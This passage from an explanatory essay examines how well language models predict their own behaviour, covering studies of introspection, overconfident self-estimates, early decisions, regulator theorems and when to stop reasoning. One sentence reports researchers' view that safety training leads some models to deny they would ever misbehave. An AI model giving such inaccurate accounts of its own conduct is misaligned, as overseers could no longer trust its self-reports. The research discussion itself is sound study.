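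*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that such a test can easily mislead. In one earlier experiment, models received a false claim that contradicted something they had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They had to predict labels, derived from their internal activity, for how strongly the learned belief and the false claim each influenced them. For the learned belief, Llama 3 70B chose the right label out of three 46 percent of the time. A simple classifier scored 50 percent using only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's later processing.

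Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' result may involve privileged access, but they don't regard self-simulation as introspection, because the model need not represent anything about its own internal states. This distinction matters for claims about self-awareness but matters less for self-prediction, where any method that gives the right answer is enough.

### Predicting success

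Models could save a lot of time on long tasks if they knew in advance which ones they would fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve.

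In a second experiment, a model could accept or decline nine jobs in a row. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, became more selective after failing, and their profits rose. Others, such as GPT-4.1, kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities of success, so the losses came mainly from poor self-prediction.

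More recent models are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 difficult repairs to real software and another copy estimate the chance that each repair worked. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked AI agents to build forecasting models from simulated data and state the chance that these would beat a simple average. The figures for the second task cover only cases where the agent concluded that returns were predictable.

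| Model | Task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 61% | 27% |
| Opus | Forecasting | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | Forecasting | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | Forecasting | 66% | 35% |

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chance of success before starting work. Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent. Given one successful repair and one failed repair, GPT's and Claude's estimates were higher for the successful one about 62 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Estimates made after seeing the finished repair were, if anything, slightly worse at telling successes from failures, perhaps because a plausible-looking repair makes the model more confident. Asking the model to look for bugs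 lowered its confidence and made its estimates more accurate on average.

Overconfidence varies a lot between models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers tasks done by typing computer commands, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41.

*rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to predict the results of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low. The forecasts were better than a simple base rate. But a model that had read only the original paper and the experimental plans did about as well as the agent, which had also done its own reading and searching. An experiment's result depends on the world as well as on the agent, so this is a weaker test of self-prediction than the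 others.

### Is the decision there before the reasoning?

A model that reasons for thousands of tokens might settle on its answer early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to use an external tool, such as a search engine. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Altering this activity reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often then justified the new decision.

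A final answer may not always be there to read in advance. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied a small reasoning model answering questions with four options. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it later rejected, a classifier could identify that option 79 percent of the time, but the final answer only 30 percent of the time, hardly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. An apparent early decision may therefore be just what the model is about to write.

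Even when a model's activity contains a signal of its decision, the model may have no way to use that signal when someone asks what it will do. An outside classifier can detect the signal because researchers trained it specifically for that task.

### Where the errors come from

Random sampling explains little of the error. Binder and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so sampling doesn't account for the score of 49 percent. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well a perfect forecaster would score given the noise in their measurements. Even when given the exact test questions, models typically reached only about 27 percent of that score. Gemini's predicted success rate was 77 percent and its actual rate was 22 percent. Sampling can't explain that gap either, since chance errors of that size would average out over 100 tasks.

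Training explains much more. Models got better at predicting themselves when researchers trained them on their own behaviour, and Zeng and colleagues improved the overall scores of three families of models by rewarding correct self-predictions. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own habits. But it does include a lot of text about how AI systems behave, which would explain why they found that models describe AI systems in general. They also think that safety training makes some models deny that they would ever misbehave.

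Some errors occur because the model has information it can't access. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. The model had to learn each character's preferences about features such as price and noise from examples of choices. It was not trained to describe those preferences.

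Early in training, the model's choices already matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but it described the preferences behind its choices poorly (0.25). Later, the correlations were 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for descriptions. In between, the model had moved the preferences to earlier steps of its calculation. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put things into words could then use the preferences. When they forced a smaller model to store preferences in its earlier steps, it also described them more accurately.

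A model's habits may be harder for it to report than its preferences. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model computes its reply to one prompt, the computation contains the features of that reply, so training can teach the model to report them. No single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of prompts. To find that rate, the model would have to answer many prompts and count how often it gave in.

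Other errors come from a lack of computation. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) found in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that models were generally poor at predicting things such as whether they would refuse a question, and that larger models weren't consistently better. They attribute this to language models being unable to run themselves. A model has very little time if it must forecast immediately what it will decide after long reasoning, and no general method can predict every decision early. But software that let the model run a copy of itself first would remove much of this difficulty.

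None of these errors is evidence of a diagonal limit. The tests never feed a forecast into the run it describes, so nothing in that run can read the forecast and do the opposite. The lists of questions are finite, and a stored table could answer every question on them as well as sampling allows. A language model can be asked a yes-or-no question that it must get wrong, such as whether its next word will be "no", but these tests don't include such questions.

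Retraining comes closest to Ismael's box, because it makes a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about itself. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily they agreed with statements, which changed that tendency. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they still partly described how it used to behave. Unlike the box, though, this change doesn't work against the prediction. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour barely changed, and after one round of training its predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with both its old and new behaviour, which is close to a fixed point.

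## Do these limits force a strong reasoner to have a partial self-model?

The limits force a self-model to be partial only in a weak sense: for every reasoner, there is some question about itself that it doesn't answer correctly. They don't force the self-model to be wrong or vague about anything the reasoner needs to know. The argument for a stronger conclusion goes like this:

1. No reasoner can fully predict or verify itself.
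2. Strong reasoners exist, or could exist.
3. So strong reasoning doesn't need a complete self-model.
4. So any self-model that strong reasoning does need is partial and approximate.

### Where the argument breaks

Premise 1 is true if "fully" means "on every question", although the part about verification holds only for consistent systems with enough arithmetic. Premise 2 is hardly controversial if "strong" means good at difficult tasks, such as proving theorems. Step 3 follows because a limit on all reasoners also applies to strong ones. But "complete self-model" must then mean a model that answers every question about the reasoner, not the complete program text, which a reasoner can have.

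Step 4 doesn't follow, as an analogy with libraries shows. No catalogue can list exactly those catalogues that don't list themselves, because it would have to list itself if and only if it didn't. Good libraries exist, so a good library doesn't need such a catalogue. The impossibility of that catalogue is no reason to think that the one a library does need must contain errors about its books.

Some tasks even require a perfect self-model. Suppose a robot arm works beside people and must announce each movement before making it, and one wrong announcement could injure someone. Its program can plan a movement, announce it and then carry out the plan, so these self-predictions are always right as long as the hardware works. The theorems allow this because nothing in the program makes the arm do anything other than what it announced.

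### Unanswered, late or coarse

"Partial" can mean that some questions get no correct answer, that answers come too late to be useful, or that answers leave out detail. Different limits cause each of these.

| Gap in the self-model | Limit that forces it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer | Diagonal arguments and Löb's theorem | At least one question for each reasoner, and proofs of its own soundness |
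| Late answers | The time hierarchy theorem | Some decisions, for any general method of prediction |
| Coarse answers | The counting argument about memory | A record of the whole present state, if the record is smaller than the machine and every state can occur |

A reasoner can't close one of these gaps by accepting another. Extra time doesn't help Quiz correctly answer "Will you print no in reply to this question?", and neither does allowing a less detailed answer, since a yes or no is already as coarse as possible. A reasoner with too little memory to record its whole state may still predict its next decision exactly, before making it.

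None of these limits forces a reasoner to believe something false about itself, as long as it can decline to answer. They also don't force it to use probabilities, since a reasoner that has worked out its next output can state that output.

### How accurate can it be?

The theorems set no general limit below 100 percent on a self-model's accuracy, because the highest possible score depends on the task. Suppose a reasoner must answer 100 questions about its own behaviour, and one of them is "Will you print no in reply to this question?" If the correct answers to the other 99 don't depend on its replies, the reasoner can answer them all correctly from a stored table, so the highest possible score is 99 percent. It would be 100 percent without that one question, and zero if all 100 questions were like it.

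A reasoner can, in principle, answer most practical questions about itself with perfect accuracy. It might need to know how long a calculation will take, how often it makes arithmetic mistakes, or whether it will accept a certain kind of job. Predicting these things becomes paradoxical only if something reads the prediction and acts against it. The correct answers may still be hard to find, but how hard depends on the question, and language models' poor scores have other causes.

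### Can an agent know how far ahead it can predict?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that one useful piece of self-knowledge is out of reach: how far ahead an agent's own predictions remain accurate. The argument concerns chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that a starting error ε grows to at least Cεe^(λt) after time t, where C and λ are positive constants of the system. Then a prediction can stay within a tolerance δ for no longer than

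T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

For example, suppose an agent forecasts temperature, its errors double every day, and C is 1. If it starts with an error of a thousandth of a degree and tolerates an error of one degree, its horizon is about 10 days. Measuring the starting temperature ten times more precisely extends the horizon to about 13 days.

So an agent that knows these constants can calculate its horizon. Ganguly claims only that no consistent reasoner can do so for arbitrary chaotic environments, and supports this with a proof sketch that draws on the halting problem and Gödel's second theorem. The sketch has gaps:

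- It compares finding the horizon with the halting problem because the agent would have to simulate without any limit. But the formula itself gives a limit, so an agent that knows the constants can stop there. A proof would have to show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment whose horizon reveals whether the program halts.
- It infers from Gödel's theorem that some true statements about the agent's prediction errors are unprovable. That theorem concerns statements of consistency, and the sketch doesn't connect the two.

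The claim may still be true in the sense that no single method finds the horizon in every environment, since programs can't decide most questions about arbitrary programs. Even then, an agent could know its horizon for the weather, or estimate it by comparing its old forecasts with what happened.

Ganguly also says that these limits leave the agent with a model of only part of its own reasoning system. But by the recursion theorem, the model can contain the agent's whole program.

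### Must a capable system have a self-model at all?

The theorems rule out certain self-models but don't require a system to have one, so they are compatible with a capable system that represents nothing about itself. Showing that capability requires a self-model would take a different kind of theorem.

The best-known candidate for a result that would require a reasoner to have a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps results steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for a room. Conant and Ashby measure steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the result is always the same and rises as results become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible. Entropy doesn't measure whether the result is desirable, so a thermostat that always left the room at 5 degrees would count as optimal.

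To prove this, suppose that in the same state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different results. If these two results make up 60 and 40 percent of all results, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator took the action with the more common result more often, the split might become 70 to 30, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any state must therefore all have the same result, and the simplest optimal regulator takes just one action in each state.

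The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They accept that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but call these unnecessarily complex.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would qualify. *General agents contain world models* notes that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would also qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's exact state, so it doesn't need to infer that state.

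### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, a courier might hear a report on flooded roads in the morning, have room for only brief notes, and learn the delivery address in the afternoon. A note about one road may be enough if every delivery goes to the same house, but if the address could be anywhere, the courier has to note everything in the report that could affect any route.

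The theorem needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to store some of it until it decides.
- The regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two morning reports justify different beliefs about the roads, at least one possible address must call for a different route.

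Under these conditions, the stored notes are equivalent to the exact probabilities that the courier should assign to the state of the roads after hearing the report. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that a necessary model must be approximate. If the notes were only roughly right, the courier would choose a worse route for at least one address.

### Does this apply to a model of oneself?

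Conant and Ashby wrote about a regulator's model of the rest of the system and concluded that the brain must model its environment, but the mathematics can also apply to parts of the regulator itself. Suppose a robot tests its battery in the morning and receives its jobs in the afternoon. If different battery levels call for different choices of job, the robot has to store what it learned about the battery.

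The theorem doesn't extend as easily to the process that makes the decision. The original proof takes the frequencies of the system's states as given and then optimizes the response to them. That can work for how often a battery is low in the morning, but how often a reasoner chooses an action depends on the policy it is trying to choose.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that explicitly includes systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady. It shows that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates consistently as it acts and senses. These beliefs are about the system's environment, even when the system regulates itself, and they may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, does its job without changing its state, so an observer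 can interpret it as having a single belief that never changes.

More recent theorems set a minimum accuracy, but for models of the environment. *General agents contain world models* considers an agent whose chance of reaching any goal with up to n steps is at least 90 percent of the best possible. If an action has a 50 percent chance of a certain result, anyone who can observe how the agent chooses between goals can recover that chance to within about 7.5 percentage points when n = 100, and to within 0.75 when n = 10,000. The model therefore has to become more accurate as the goals get longer. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, although the model recoverable from them is less accurate.

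Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves similar results for agents that do well on average, and states the general principle that tasks can force an agent to make a distinction only if they test it. So good performance requires a self-model only if facts about the agent affect which choice is best, and how accurate the model must be depends on how much difference those facts make.

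### Ten more seconds of search

A simple decision shows how little accuracy may be enough. A program that plans delivery routes for 50 vans already has a usable plan, and it can either send out the vans or search for ten more seconds. The drivers earn $14.40 an hour each, so ten seconds of waiting costs $2 in total wages.

The program keeps a record of its earlier searches. At this stage, 30 percent of them found a better plan within ten seconds, and the better plan saved $20 on average. The program therefore forecasts an average saving of 0.3 × $20 = $6. This is more than $2, so it searches.

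The 30 percent figure is the reasoner's rough estimate about itself, and today's problem may be unusual, so the table shows what happens if the true chance of finding a better plan is different.

| True chance | Average saving | Right choice | Loss from searching anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.00 | Search | None |
| 30% | $6.00 | Search | None |
| 12% | $2.40 | Search | None |
| 8% | $1.60 | Stop | $0.40 |
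| 1% | $0.20 | Stop | $1.80 |

Searching is the right choice whenever the true chance is above 10 percent, so the program would still choose correctly if its forecast were almost three times too high or far too low.

A forecast error is more likely to make the program choose wrongly near the break-even point, but a wrong choice there loses less money. The program chooses wrongly only if the $2 cost lies between the forecast saving and the true average saving. It then loses the difference between the true saving and $2, which can't be larger than the forecast error. If the forecast is off by 50 cents, the program loses at most 50 cents on average.

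Nayebi gives an exact formula for choices between two options that may succeed or fail. The share of the best possible success rate that an agent loses is

(chance of choosing the worse option) × (difference between the two success rates) ÷ (better success rate).

Suppose a program succeeds 84 percent of the time if it keeps searching and 80 percent of the time if it stops. Making the wrong choice in a quarter of cases reduces its success rate by only about 1.2 percent relative to always choosing correctly. If the rates were 80 and 20 percent, the same share of mistakes would reduce it by almost 19 percent.

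### When thinking is worth its cost

The route planner estimates what researchers call the value of computation, an idea that *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. This value is the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

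The words "continuing in the best way" matter because a search may help only after several steps. Suppose each ten seconds of search costs $2, and the next ten seconds will find nothing, but the ten seconds after that will save $10. A planner that looks only one step ahead sees a cost of $2 and no benefit, so it stops. Searching for 20 seconds would have saved $10 at a cost of $4. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that, given correct probabilities, whenever this shortsighted rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy continues too. However, the shortsighted rule often stops too early.

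They also prove a limit that doesn't require forecasting any particular search. The average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing the best plan would save $30 on average, the route planner should average at most 15 ten-second searches, though a particular run may need many more.

Forecasting also takes time. Suppose the planner's rough forecasts lead to a wrong choice one time in ten, and each wrong choice loses $1 on average. The rough forecasts then cost 10 cents per decision. A perfect forecast that took one second to compute would cost 20 cents in wages, so the rough one is better. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out more generally that perfect reasoning about one's own reasoning is often worse than none, because it reaches the same solution with more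 computation. A moderate amount can be better than either. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) derives the best way to divide time between analysing a problem-solving method and running it, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses approximations because the best general method is impractical.

This is a much better reason to expect approximate self-models than the theorems provide, but it holds only when exact self-knowledge takes more resources than it is worth. It doesn't apply where exact self-knowledge takes almost no resources, as with the arm that announces its planned movements, or where mistakes are serious enough to justify using more resources for accuracy.

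### Knowing when to stop in practice

Some software already forecasts its own performance. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein) describes a system that predicts how much its solution will improve while it is still working, and uses the prediction to decide when to stop. For language models that reason in writing, *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores each stopping point as 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for every token used.

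*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model benefits from further reasoning by randomly assigning token limits to repeated runs on the same question and comparing how often the answers are right under each limit. A model with a record of these results could estimate its chance of improving an answer in much the same way that the route planner does.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods for deciding when a model should stop reasoning, and compared them with an "oracle" that uses the answer key to pick the smallest of 12 token limits at which the model was right. On mathematics and science questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 38.1 percent without reasoning, 82.4 percent when it reasoned for as long as it chose, and 89.4 percent with the oracle. The oracle added seven percentage points,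 but perfect knowledge of when to stop would probably add less, because some of the oracle's correct answers were lucky. The most accurate of the ten methods only matched the 82.4 percent and saved few tokens, and the methods that saved more tokens gave more wrong answers.
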